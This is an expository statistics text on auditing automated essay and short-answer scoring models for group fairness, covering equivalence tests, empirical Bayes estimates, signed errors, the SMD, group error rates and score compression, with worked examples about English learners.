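An evaluator who wants to show that something did not change, such as the advantaged group's scores, cannot rely on a non-significant test. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical check for group disparities detected the same artificial disparity in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected disparity in a small group as unresolved.

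An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter, and then checks whether the data rule that out. The evaluator first decides how large a change would matter, say 0.05 points in either direction. One test checks for an increase of at least that size, and another for a decrease. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the change is too small to matter. In practice, the evaluator checks that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

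With 40 English learners and 300 other students, the 90% interval for the change in the gap extends 0.138 points on either side of the estimate, so the test could not succeed even if the observed change were exactly zero. The test would need about 540 answers from each group for success to be possible, and more for it to be likely. The average score of the other students can be estimated more precisely because it uses all 300 of their answers. Its 90% interval extends 0.047 points on either side, so the test could just succeed if the observed change were almost zero.

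*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) bases an audit on this kind of test, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. With 40 English learners, the right verdict on the change in the gap is insufficient information. The paper's data on 34 car insurers in Illinois also show that a statistically significant result can be too small to be important. On one test of discrimination, all 34 insurers had statistically significant results, but only 16 exceeded the size that Huang and Hooker had set as important.

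An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) requires auditors to fix the allowable disparity in advance. Singh and colleagues suggest basing it on the disparity in the system already in use. For a scoring model, another possible reference point is the difference between two human raters' average scores for the same group.

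### Empirical Bayes estimates for small groups

A testing programme with only 40 English learners' answers to each question usually has many questions, and empirical Bayes methods use the results from all of them to improve the estimate for each. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, published in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics* in December 2025, presents a version designed for scoring models. According to its abstract, the method is robust to small samples and outperforms traditional approaches.

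The basic calculation is a weighted average. In his lecture slides on *Empirical Bayes Methods*, Walters gives it as

new estimate = w × (the question's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average over all questions)

where w = σ² / (σ² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the question's own result, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values across questions. The noisier the result, the smaller w becomes and the closer the estimate moves to the average.

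Suppose the gap narrowed by 0.03 on average across a test's questions and the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.04. On the spoon question, the gap narrowed by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.084. This result gets a weight of 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0071), or about 0.18, so the new estimate is 0.18 × 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.03, or about 0.041, which is less than half the observed narrowing.

The 2025 method also uses loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. In the example, assuming normal distributions, there is roughly a 40% chance that the gap truly narrowed by more than 0.05. If overlooking such a narrowing has a loss of 2 and investigating a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.8 for ignoring the question and 0.6 for investigating it. Investigating is therefore the better choice, even though the change would not be significant in an ordinary test.

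Researchers at the testing organisation ETS developed this approach for differential item functioning (DIF), where they also had to work with small groups. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997) assumed that the true differences between groups follow a normal distribution across questions and used that distribution to adjust each question's result. In *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000) added loss functions, which account for the costs of mistakes. When Zwick and Thayer (2002) simulated computerised tests with groups averaging 117 and 40 members, the adjusted results were promising even at that size. In some simulations, however, loss functions did no better than an ordinary test with a more lenient significance threshold.

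*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) tested empirical Bayes on eight prediction tasks. On six of them, it was at least as precise as both separate estimates for each group and a regression method. However, the method needs enough questions to estimate σ, and five or ten give only a rough figure. It also assumes that the questions resemble one another. If the retrained model distorts scores on a single question because of an unusual word in English learners' answers, the calculation will pull that question's result towards the others and make the distortion look smaller. An evaluator should therefore publish the unadjusted result for each question beside the adjusted one, with the number of English learners' answers behind it.

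## Splitting the change in the gap into each group's movement

Once an evaluator is satisfied that a gap has really narrowed, the next step is to find out how far each group's average machine score moved, and whether it moved towards or away from the group's human average. This takes no new data, only the human and machine averages for each group, calculated on the same test answers.

### How signed errors determine the gap

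A group's machine average is its human average plus its signed error. Write H for a human average, M for a machine average and e for a signed error, with A for the advantaged group and B for the minority group:

M_A = H_A + e_A

M_B = H_B + e_B

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

M_A − M_B = (H_A − H_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The machine gap therefore equals the human gap plus the advantaged group's signed error minus the minority group's signed error. If the two errors are equal, the machine gap equals the human gap, however large the errors are.

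If an old and a new model score the same test answers, the human gap is the same for both and drops out:

change in the gap = change in e_A − change in e_B

The human averages are fixed too, so each group's signed error changes by as much as its machine average. In Ch'ng and Chua's experiment, for example, the gap narrowed because the demographic labels raised English learners' machine average slightly more than other students'.

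A gap narrows whenever the minority group's average rises relative to the advantaged group's. There are four basic ways for this to happen:

| | Towards the human average | Away from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group's scores rise | Corrects under-scoring | Over-scores the group |
| Advantaged group's scores fall | Corrects over-scoring | Under-scores the group |

The two changes in the middle column are improvements, as long as the raters scored both groups fairly. Lower scores for the advantaged group can therefore be a correction, and higher scores for the minority group can be a mistake. The four changes can also occur together. If a group's average moves past the human average, the first part of the change corrects an error and the rest creates a new one.

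### Four retrained models compared

On another invented question, raters give non-English learners an average score of 1.20 and English learners 0.70. The original model's average scores are 1.25 and 0.65. Developers then add English learners' answers to the training data. The table shows four possible results.

| | Average, non-English learners | Average, English learners | Gap | Signed error, non-English learners | Signed error, English learners |
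|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | | |
| Original model | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Model 1 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Model 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Model 4 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 all reproduce the human gap of 0.50, but only Model 1 is right on average for both groups.

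In Model 2, English learners' average stayed at 0.65, and the gap narrowed because non-English learners lost 0.10 points. Half of that loss corrected the original over-scoring, and the other half was new under-scoring. In Model 3, English learners gained 0.10 points. Half of that gain corrected the original under-scoring, and the other half took them above the raters' average.

Model 4 has the narrowest gap, and its average score for English learners is exactly right, but it lowers the average for non-English learners by 0.15 points. The first 0.05 corrects scores that were too high, and the remaining 0.10 makes them too low, a larger error than either group had under the original model. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the gap, or only at English learners, would still favor Model 4.

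A published study may give the gap and the overall average but not the average for each group. If it also gives the groups' shares of the test answers, a reader can work out the missing figures:

advantaged group's average = overall average + minority group's share × gap

Suppose English learners wrote 15% of the answers, and a model has an overall average of 1.075 and a gap of 0.50. Non-English learners then average 1.075 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 1.15, and English learners average 0.50 less, or 0.65. These are Model 2's averages. Model 1's overall average would be 1.125, and Model 3's would be 1.175.

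With real data, all these averages are uncertain, including the original model's average error. Suppose the original model matches the rater on 75% of answers and misses the rest by one point. With 300 test answers from non-English learners, the standard error of the model's mean signed error is about 0.5 / √300, or 0.029. The 95% confidence interval around the apparent over-scoring of 0.05 runs from about −0.01 to +0.11. An evaluator could then be fairly sure that Model 2 had lowered this group's average without knowing whether any of the drop corrected an error.

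### The standardized mean difference

An error of 0.10 points matters more on a scale of 0 to 2 than on a scale of 1 to 6. To compare errors on different scales, evaluators use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (group's machine average − group's human average) / standard deviation of the scores

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) uses one of two denominators: the standard deviation of the human scores for the whole sample, or the square root of the average of the human and machine variances. When every group's error is divided by the same number, the advantaged group's SMD minus the minority group's is the difference between the machine gap and the human gap, in standard deviations.

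The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, gives a standard deviation of 0.75 for human scores on one two-point reading question. With that figure, the original model in the example has an SMD of +0.07 for non-English learners and −0.07 for English learners. Model 4's SMD for non-English learners is −0.13.

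The usual warning levels go back to Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives the limit for the whole sample as 0.15 in either direction. Loukina and colleagues give 0.10 as the limit for a single group. Practice is looser, since ETS describes the usual limit for groups as a small value "such as 0.10 or 0.15".

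Model 4 would fail a limit of 0.10 but pass one of 0.15, and Models 2 and 3 would pass both. With Model 2, the SMD for non-English learners fell from +0.07 to −0.07, a drop of 0.13 standard deviations before rounding, yet neither value reached a warning level. An evaluator checking for lower scores in the advantaged group therefore needs the change in the SMD as well as its value for each model.

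ETS says the limits should work as checkpoints in a wider judgement. It describes a test on which two questions had SMDs above 0.10 for a racial or ethnic group. The testing programme kept the question with an SMD of 0.12 because the group was small and reviewers found nothing unfair in it. The programme stopped using the other, with an SMD of 0.145, because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large, and the question substantially affected many of the group members' scores. That question had also performed poorly on other measures.

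Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which software complements human raters. Texas applies the 0.15 limit even though, by the Texas Education Agency's count, software alone determined the final score for about 72% of 9.7 million responses. For those responses, there is no second, human score to reduce the effect of a software error on the student's final score.

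The limits are of little use for small groups without a confidence interval. With 40 English learners and the same assumptions as before, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the SMD, so the true value could be well beyond 0.15 even if the measured value were zero.

A model can also exceed 0.10 without scoring equally good answers differently by group. Loukina and colleagues simulated a model by adding random noise to the human scores, using no information about the speaker's native language. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores, yet its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers. A noisy model tends to score the best answers too low and the weakest too high, and German speakers had given many of the best answers. When they compared samples with the same mix of human scores in every language group, the SMDs fell below 0.02.

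### Other statistics with the same name

Loukina and colleagues calculated those SMDs in a way that would hide the difference between Models 1, 2 and 3. They converted the human scores and the machine scores to z-scores by subtracting each set's overall average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes any error that all groups share. Model 2 under-scores everyone by 0.05 and Model 3 over-scores everyone by 0.05, so if their scores are equally spread out, both get a z-score SMD of zero for each group, the same as Model 1. The z-score version helps find groups whose scoring error differs from the rest. To tell whether the advantaged group's scores have dropped too far, an evaluator needs the version based on the original scores.

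The sign of the SMD can also be reversed. On the Texas reading question, the machine average was 0.88, the human average was 0.83, and the reported SMD was −0.06. The Texas Education Agency evidently subtracted the machine average from the human average, so a negative SMD in its report means over-scoring by the machine.

The most misleading case is an SMD that compares two groups of people. Outside automated scoring, the term commonly means the gap between two groups' mean scores, measured in standard deviations. The human gap of 0.50 in the example would be an SMD of 0.67, which is ordinary for a difference between groups but would be extremely large for a signed error.

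*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) may report differences between groups rather than signed errors. It defines the SMD as machine minus human, and the overall value for the model trained on the plain essays is about −0.02. But the values for individual groups include −0.59 for English learners and +0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander students. If these are signed errors, the model under-scored English learners by more than half a standard deviation, even though it agreed with the raters better than the raters agreed with each other. The values look more like differences between groups, which in Ch'ng and Chua's essays were several times larger than the signed errors of the model without labels. A reader who applied the 0.10 limit to such a difference would be faulting the model for a gap that the raters also found.

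### Synthetic essays that lowered every group's scores

*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which adding minority-group data lowered the advantaged group's scores and made them more accurate on average. The ETS researchers used PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which raters had scored from 1 to 6. Of 12,875 essays on seven topics, they set 2,000 aside for evaluation and trained on the rest. White students had written 47% of the training essays, Hispanic students 28% and Black students 17%. Asian students and a combined group of others had each written between 4% and 5%.

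To get more minority-group essays, the researchers asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write them. Each request included five real essays that had the same score and came from students in the same racial or ethnic group, but did not name the group. The model had to guess the group, then write new essays in the same style that would earn the same score. Nobody scored the new essays, and the researchers assumed that each deserved the requested score.

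Both language models guessed the group correctly for only about a third of the essays. GPT-4 most often guessed Asian and GPT-4o most often guessed White, regardless of the examples. Badola and colleagues split the essays by whether the guess was correct, which gave four sets of 1,182 to 3,035 essays. They added each set in turn to the original training data, leaving out the essays modelled on White students' work, and trained the same small scoring model on each combination.

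The model trained only on real essays over-scored every group, with SMDs from 0.15 for White students to 0.18 for the combined group. The other four models all gave every group lower average scores, which were closer to the raters' averages. Their SMDs ranged from −0.02 to +0.09, so every group moved from above the 0.10 limit to below it.

Badola and colleagues do not give the models' average scores, but their other figures are enough to estimate them. Multiplying a group's SMD by the standard deviation of its human scores gives its approximate signed error, and adding that to the human average gives the machine average. For White students and the original model, this is 3.09 + 0.146 × 1.07, or about 3.25. The table gives the results for the three largest groups. The machine averages could be off by 0.01 or 0.02, because most of the published SMDs have only two decimal places and the exact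 standard deviation used is uncertain. The gaps are differences between unrounded averages.

| Source of the scores | White | Black | Hispanic | White–Black gap | White–Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Model, real essays only | 3.25 | 2.83 | 3.03 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Model, GPT-4 essays, correct guesses | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
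| Model, GPT-4 essays, wrong guesses | 3.08 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Model, GPT-4o essays, correct guesses | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model, GPT-4o essays, wrong guesses | 3.14 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

White students' average fell by between 0.07 and 0.17 points in the four models. That drop doesn't by itself show that the synthetic essays harmed them, because the original model had scored them about 0.16 points too high and all four changes brought their average closer to the raters'.

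The gap is just as misleading here. In the model trained with GPT-4o's wrong-guess essays, the White–Black gap rose from about 0.41 to 0.45, further from the human gap of 0.40. But the signed error shrank for both groups, from about +0.16 to +0.05 for White students and from about +0.14 to zero for Black students. The gap widened because the new model removed all of the over-scoring for Black students but only two-thirds of it for White students, so Black students' scores fell further. Agreement with the raters also improved, with QWK rising from 0.836 to 0.842 for White students and from 0.808 to 0.825 for Black students. This model agreed best with the raters overall, but an evaluator looking for a narrow gap would have rejected it.

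A smaller signed error did not always come with better agreement. With GPT-4's correct-guess essays, the signed error for Black students fell from about +0.14 to +0.03, but agreement (QWK) also fell, from 0.808 to 0.799.

The original model over-scored White and Black students almost equally, with SMDs of 0.146 and 0.148, so there was little unequal scoring between the two groups to reduce. Badola and colleagues describe the lower SMDs as a reduction in bias, but the synthetic essays mostly reduced an over-scoring that all groups shared. By the stricter test of equal errors across groups, the model trained with GPT-4o's wrong-guess essays did slightly worse than the original, with SMDs of 0.05 and 0.00.

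The evaluation set contained 894 essays by White students and 366 by Black students. If the change in an essay's score from one model to another has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is about 0.017 for the change in White students' average and 0.031 for the change in the White–Black gap. A 0.10 fall in White students' average is then far too large to be due to the choice of evaluation essays, but a 0.04 widening of the gap could easily be. The White–Hispanic gap widened by about 0.09 (roughly three standard errors) with GPT-4o's correct-guess essays, and there too both groups' signed errors shrank.

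These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, and Badola and colleagues report only one run for each training set and no confidence intervals. A repeat run would be most useful for the original model, because its over-scoring is unexpected. Its training essays had an average human score of 2.92 and the evaluation essays 2.95, and a model trained to minimise squared errors, as this one was, usually gets the overall average about right. If the over-scoring was an accident of one run, retraining with a new seed might have removed it without any synthetic essays. Ormerod provides some evidence against this, having trained a different scoring model on PERSUADE essays ten times and found that its overall SMD stayed between −0.027 and −0.018. If Badola and colleagues' model was equally stable, chance would not explain a fall in the overall SMD from 0.15 to 0.06 or less.

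They also used the 2,000 evaluation essays to decide when to stop training. Each model made 20 passes through its training data, and they kept the version with the lowest error and highest QWK on those essays, then reported its results on the same essays. ETS advises against this in its own guidance, which reserves the evaluation sample for the final model. This probably makes all five models look somewhat better than they are and could also affect the comparison between them.

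The experiment also does not show that the added essays had to come from minority groups. The wrong-guess essays from GPT-4o gave the highest overall QWK, 0.833, but there were more than twice as many of them as correct-guess essays. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had each produced over 1,000 usable essays modelled on White students' work. Training a model with only those added would have shown whether extra synthetic essays of any kind lower the scores.

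## Checking accuracy and types of error within each group

Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a group's signed error can shrink to zero whether its individual scores become more or less accurate. Suppose the old model under-scores English learners by an average of 0.15 points on the spoon question, and the retrained model raises their average to match the raters'. In a test set with 300 of their answers, that takes 45 extra points. If the new model adds a point to 45 answers that the old model scored a point too low, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If it leaves those errors alone and adds a point to 45 answers that were already right, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. The signed error and the score gap are the same in both cases.

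### Overall accuracy can hide opposite changes

Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the test answers. If English learners wrote 15% of the answers,

overall accuracy = 0.15 × English learners' accuracy + 0.85 × other students' accuracy

Suppose English learners wrote 300 of the 2,000 answers in a test set, and retraining raises accuracy on their answers from 0.60 to 0.70 but lowers accuracy on other students' answers from 0.80 to 0.782. The new model gets 30 more of the English learners' answers right and about 31 fewer of the other 1,700, so overall accuracy stays at about 0.77. Guo and colleagues' natural and balanced models could differ this much within each group even though their overall accuracies are nearly equal.

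Splitting accuracy by group solves this problem but makes it easy to overlook a small loss in the larger group. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the answers in each group. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then about 0.025 for the 300 English learners and 0.011 for the 1,700 other students. The English learners' gain of 0.10 is four standard errors, while the other students' loss of 0.018 is less than two. Only the gain would be statistically significant, even though about as many answers got worse as got better overall.

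### Equal accuracy with different kinds of error

Accuracy by group doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, so evaluators use error rates at a threshold. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions for answers that are either correct or incorrect. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the machine marks incorrect, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it marks correct.

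An older study of American high-school students shows how much these rates can differ even when accuracy is the same. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2021) predicted whether students would finish in the top half on a ninth-grade mathematics test. They used a national survey of more than 20,000 students and gave the model 52 facts about each student, mostly answers from students and parents, plus the student's eighth-grade mathematics grade, but left out race. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They averaged its results over 30 random splits of the data into training and test sets, with about 5,000 students in each test set.

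| | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic and Native American students |
|---|---|---|
| Share actually in the top half | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Share predicted to be in the top half | 0.580 | 0.347 |
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| False positive rate | 0.304 | 0.176 |
| False negative rate | 0.209 | 0.371 |

If a school used these predictions to assign students to advanced or basic classes, it would put 37% of the Black, Hispanic and Native American students who belonged in the advanced class into the basic one. For White and Asian students, the figure would be 21%. Two other kinds of model gave similar results.

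Much of that difference arises because the groups' error rates have different denominators. Out of every 1,000 White and Asian students, the model wrongly predicted the bottom half for about 119 and the top half for about 131. Out of every 1,000 Black, Hispanic and Native American students, it wrongly predicted the bottom half for about 141 and the top half for about 109. These counts are closer than the rates because the 119 are out of 570 students who reached the top half, while the 141 are out of 380.

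If the errors had split evenly in both groups, with 125 in each direction, each group's signed error would have been zero, but the false negative rates would still have been 0.22 (125/570) and 0.33 (125/380). That gap of 0.11 is about two-thirds of the difference that Jeong and colleagues found. They also trained a version without the five facts that best predicted race, such as family income and first language. Its predicted shares were within about 0.01 of the actual ones, and its false negative rates were 0.229 and 0.339, almost exactly what an even split would produce.

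This means that a model with equal accuracy and correct averages will have unequal false negative rates whenever the groups' true results differ, unless it makes no errors. The errors are still just as harmful to the students in the basic class. Comparing each group's rates before and after retraining avoids the problem of differing true results, because the human scores, and so the denominators, stay the same.

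### Stricter predictions for everyone

Jeong and colleagues then kept the training set at 4,120 students and raised the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For both groups, every increase lowered the false positive rate and raised the false negative rate. Overall, false positive rates fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 and false negative rates rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Each group's accuracy varied by no more than 0.05.

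Accuracy can stay this steady even when the types of error change. If half of a group belongs in the top half, a false positive rate of 0.4 and a false negative rate of 0.2 make 30% of the predictions wrong, and so do rates of 0.1 and 0.5. But the share of students predicted to be in the top half falls from 60% with the first pair of rates to 30% with the second. Signed error moves from +0.10 to −0.20, while accuracy stays at 70%.

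More minority-group data did not equalise the error rates either. The differences between the groups persisted at every mix and were slightly smaller when the model trained almost entirely on White and Asian students.

Jeong and colleagues compared the models' ROC curves to find out whether the models had become worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones. A random forest gives each student a number between 0 and 1 and predicts that the student is in the top half if the number is at least 0.5. Raising that cut-off produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate (1 minus the false negative rate) against the false positive rate at every cut-off.

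The curves for the eleven mixes almost coincided, so the models separated strong students from weak ones about equally well. But the models trained on more minority students behaved as if the cut-off had been raised. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of top-half students in those models' training data.

An evaluator can make the same comparison for a scoring model that produces a number before rounding it to a score. If a group's false negatives increase but its ROC curve doesn't change, the model has become stricter, and developers can probably undo this by adjusting the cut-off. If the curve gets worse, the model has lost some of its ability to tell good work from bad, and adjusting the cut-off won't restore it. Jeong and colleagues drew one curve for each mix, but an evaluator should also draw one for each group, since a combined curve has the same weakness as overall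 accuracy.

Their experiment is only a partial guide to automated scoring. The models predicted a future test result from survey answers, whereas a scoring model scores the work itself. English learners' answers may contain correct explanations in wording that is new to the model, and training on them could improve the curve as well as move the cut-off. The total was also fixed, so each added minority student replaced a White or Asian one. Still, the results show that changing the training mix can make predictions much harsher for everyone with little effect on accuracy, a possibility that Guo and colleagues' figures do not rule out.

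### Equal error rates with different signed errors

Conversely, a model can over-score one group more than another even when both have the same error rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025) studied German students' answers to reading questions from the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Their most accurate system used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to turn each answer into numbers, and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to score it. They found no discernible difference between boys and girls. But the system gave students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home slightly higher scores than their answers deserved, a statistically significant difference.

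Andersen and colleagues explain that the machine was generally worse at recognising incorrect answers than correct ones. A group that gives more incorrect answers therefore gets more undeserved points. Suppose the machine marks 5% of correct answers incorrect and 15% of incorrect answers correct in both groups. If raters marked 70% of one group's answers correct and 50% of the other's, the machine will mark 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 71% correct in the first group and 55% in the second. The lower-scoring group gains five percentage points and the other gains one, although the error rates are identical.

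The gap between the groups has narrowed from 20 points to 16. When both groups have the same error rates on a question with only correct and incorrect answers,

machine gap = human gap × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

The machine gap here is 0.20 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.15) = 0.16. If retraining made the model worse and raised the error rates in both groups from 5% and 15% to 10% and 20%, the machine gap would shrink further, to 0.14. The model would still satisfy equalized odds, the criterion that Latif and colleagues used.

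Error rates may differ between groups even when the machine responds only to the quality of the work. Bengs and colleagues describe two statistical models of machine errors. One assumes that all answers with the same human score have the same chance of an error, and the other lets that chance depend on the student's ability. If stronger students write clearer correct answers, the machine may recognise a higher proportion of them, which would give a group with more strong students a lower false negative rate.

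Andersen and colleagues found that differences between groups were especially clear on individual questions. Factors that increased unfairness included scoring accuracy, question difficulty and the variety of language in the answers. An evaluator should therefore check each question separately before averaging. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. In the physics study mentioned earlier, AI scoring underestimated students with weak language skills, but in the German reading test it slightly favoured students who spoke another language at home.

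### A before-and-after table for each group

The table below shows these measures for the spoon question, using invented results. The test set has 300 answers from English learners and 1,700 from other students, and accuracy changes as in the earlier example. A question scored 0, 1 or 2 has two thresholds, one between 0 and 1 and one between 1 and 2. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

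| | Non-English learners, old model | Non-English learners, new model | English learners, old model | English learners, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| False positive rate, score of 1 or more | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
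| False negative rate, score of 1 or more | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| False positive rate, score of 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| False negative rate, score of 2 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The machine gap fell from 0.50 to 0.40, which matches the human gap, and the two groups' signed errors are now equal. For English learners, false positives and false negatives both became less common at both thresholds, so the new model is better at judging their answers. For the other students, false positives fell and false negatives rose at both thresholds, so the model became stricter. Half of the narrowing came from more accurate scores for English learners and half from lower scores for the other students.

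The same reading works for other results:

| False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy and QWK | Likely change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls or stays level | Rise | More accurate scoring |
| Falls | Rises | Change little | More lenient scoring |
| Rises | Falls | Change little | Stricter scoring |
| Rises | Rises | Fall | Less ability to tell good work from bad |

If the gap narrowed because bias against the minority group fell, that group should show the pattern in the top row, and the advantaged group's results should stay level or improve. Stricter or more lenient scoring can also be an improvement if it corrects an earlier signed error. When the two thresholds show different patterns, the change is probably confined to part of the score scale, so errors need to be checked at each score level.

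Mean absolute error helps show whether a loss of accuracy comes from small or large mistakes but, like accuracy, it does not show their direction. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used it to compare essay scores for native and non-native English writers. When the language model correctly guessed the writers' first-language background, its errors were larger for non-native writers. That result alone does not show whether the model scored them too low or too high. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* describes a measure that uses regression to calculate how much of the variation in squared errors is associated with students' groups, but it also does not show the direction of the errors.

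The evaluator also needs to know what level of accuracy is realistic for each group. For each gender and racial or ethnic group, Hao and colleagues compared ChatGPT's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between two human raters. If two human raters often disagree about English learners' answers, a model can be less accurate for that group and still be at least as consistent as a person.

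Rates should appear beside the counts behind them. In the example, raters gave a 2 to only 60 of the English learners' answers. When the false negative rate for this group fell from 0.52 to 0.38, the number of these answers that the model failed to give a 2 fell by eight, from 31 to 23. Among other students, the rate rose by only five percentage points, but the number rose by 35, from 140 to 175.

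How much these errors matter depends on how they affect scores. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), which tested software that reads handwritten exam answers, argues that false negatives are the harmful errors because they take away points a student has earned, while false positives are at worst lenient. After converting the points on 61 exams into grades, it found that automated correction would lower three grades, raise four and leave 54 unchanged. The three students with lower grades could complain after seeing their corrected exams, and a person would then review the exams.

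That safeguard works only if students notice the mistake and feel able to challenge it, which may be harder for English learners. False positives can also do harm, since a school may stop giving extra help to a student whom the model wrongly labels proficient. An evaluator who ignores false positives could also mistake over-scoring of English learners for a reduction in bias.

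## Comparing score distributions and errors at each score level

When a model cannot determine an answer's quality, it usually makes the smallest errors by giving a middling score. If it does this often, its scores bunch towards the middle, with strong answers scored too low and weak ones too high. This compression narrows the gap between any two groups with different averages, even when the model treats both groups alike.

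### How compression narrows a gap

Suppose a model has no way of inferring which group a student belongs to. A simple formula for a group's average machine score is then

machine average = (1 − k) × training average + k × group's human average

The training average is the mean human score in the training data. The number k lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the model becomes less informative about the quality of the work. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the training average and leaves

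machine gap = k × human gap

In the earlier question, human scores averaged 1.20 for non-English learners and 0.70 for English learners. If non-English learners wrote 85% of the training answers, the training average is 1.125.

| k | Average, non-English learners | Average, English learners | Gap | Signed error, non-English learners | Signed error, English learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
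| 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.45 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.30 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 | −0.075 | +0.425 |

A fall in k from 0.9 to 0.6 narrows the gap by 0.15 points. About 85% of that comes from higher scores for English learners, because their human average is much further from the training average. At k = 0 everyone gets the same score and the gap vanishes, which is close to what happened to Guo and colleagues' model trained only on English learners. (Adding English learners' answers also lowers the training average, but in this formula that moves both groups equally.)

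Strong English learners lose points, even though English learners as a group gain 0.13 and other students lose 0.02. An evaluator who saw only the group averages might take them for good news. At k = 0.6, answers that raters scored 2 get an average of 0.4 × 1.125 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.65 from the machine, whoever wrote them, and answers that raters scored 0 get 0.45. English learners gain as a group only because more of their answers are at the bottom of the scale.

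For a model trained to minimise squared errors, k is roughly the square of the correlation between machine and human scores. In Loukina and colleagues' noisy simulated model, that correlation was 0.83, so k is about 0.69. The human scores averaged 2.755 across the six language groups and 3.35 for German speakers. The formula therefore predicts an average machine score for German speakers of 2.755 + 0.69 × (3.35 − 2.755), or about 3.17, compared with the reported 3.16.

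QWK is not very sensitive to this. The QWK formula in RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's open-source software for evaluating scoring models, reduces to 2k / (1 + k) under the same conditions. A model could therefore shrink every group difference by 40% (k = 0.6) and still have a QWK of 0.75, above the 0.70 that Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, give as the level required for operational scoring.

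The formula's main assumption, that the model cannot infer group membership, is doubtful for English learners. Wang and colleagues compared answers with the same human score. Given one answer from each group, a simple classifier using BERT's internal representation could pick out the English learner's about 80% of the time. A model that uses such signals may pull each answer's score towards the average for the group it seems to come from. With k still at 0.6, an answer that deserves a 2 would then average 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.48 if an English learner wrote it and 1.68 if another student did. The gap between the groups' average scores would stay at 0.50, the same as the human gap, even though equally good answers got different scores.

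### Checks on the distribution of scores

The most direct check is a histogram of human and machine scores for each group. The counts below are invented for a test set with 400 answers per group and a model with k = 0.6.

| | Non-English learners, human | Non-English learners, machine | English learners, human | English learners, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 0 | 80 | 52 | 180 | 107 |
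| Answers scored 1 | 160 | 228 | 160 | 238 |
| Answers scored 2 | 160 | 120 | 60 | 55 |
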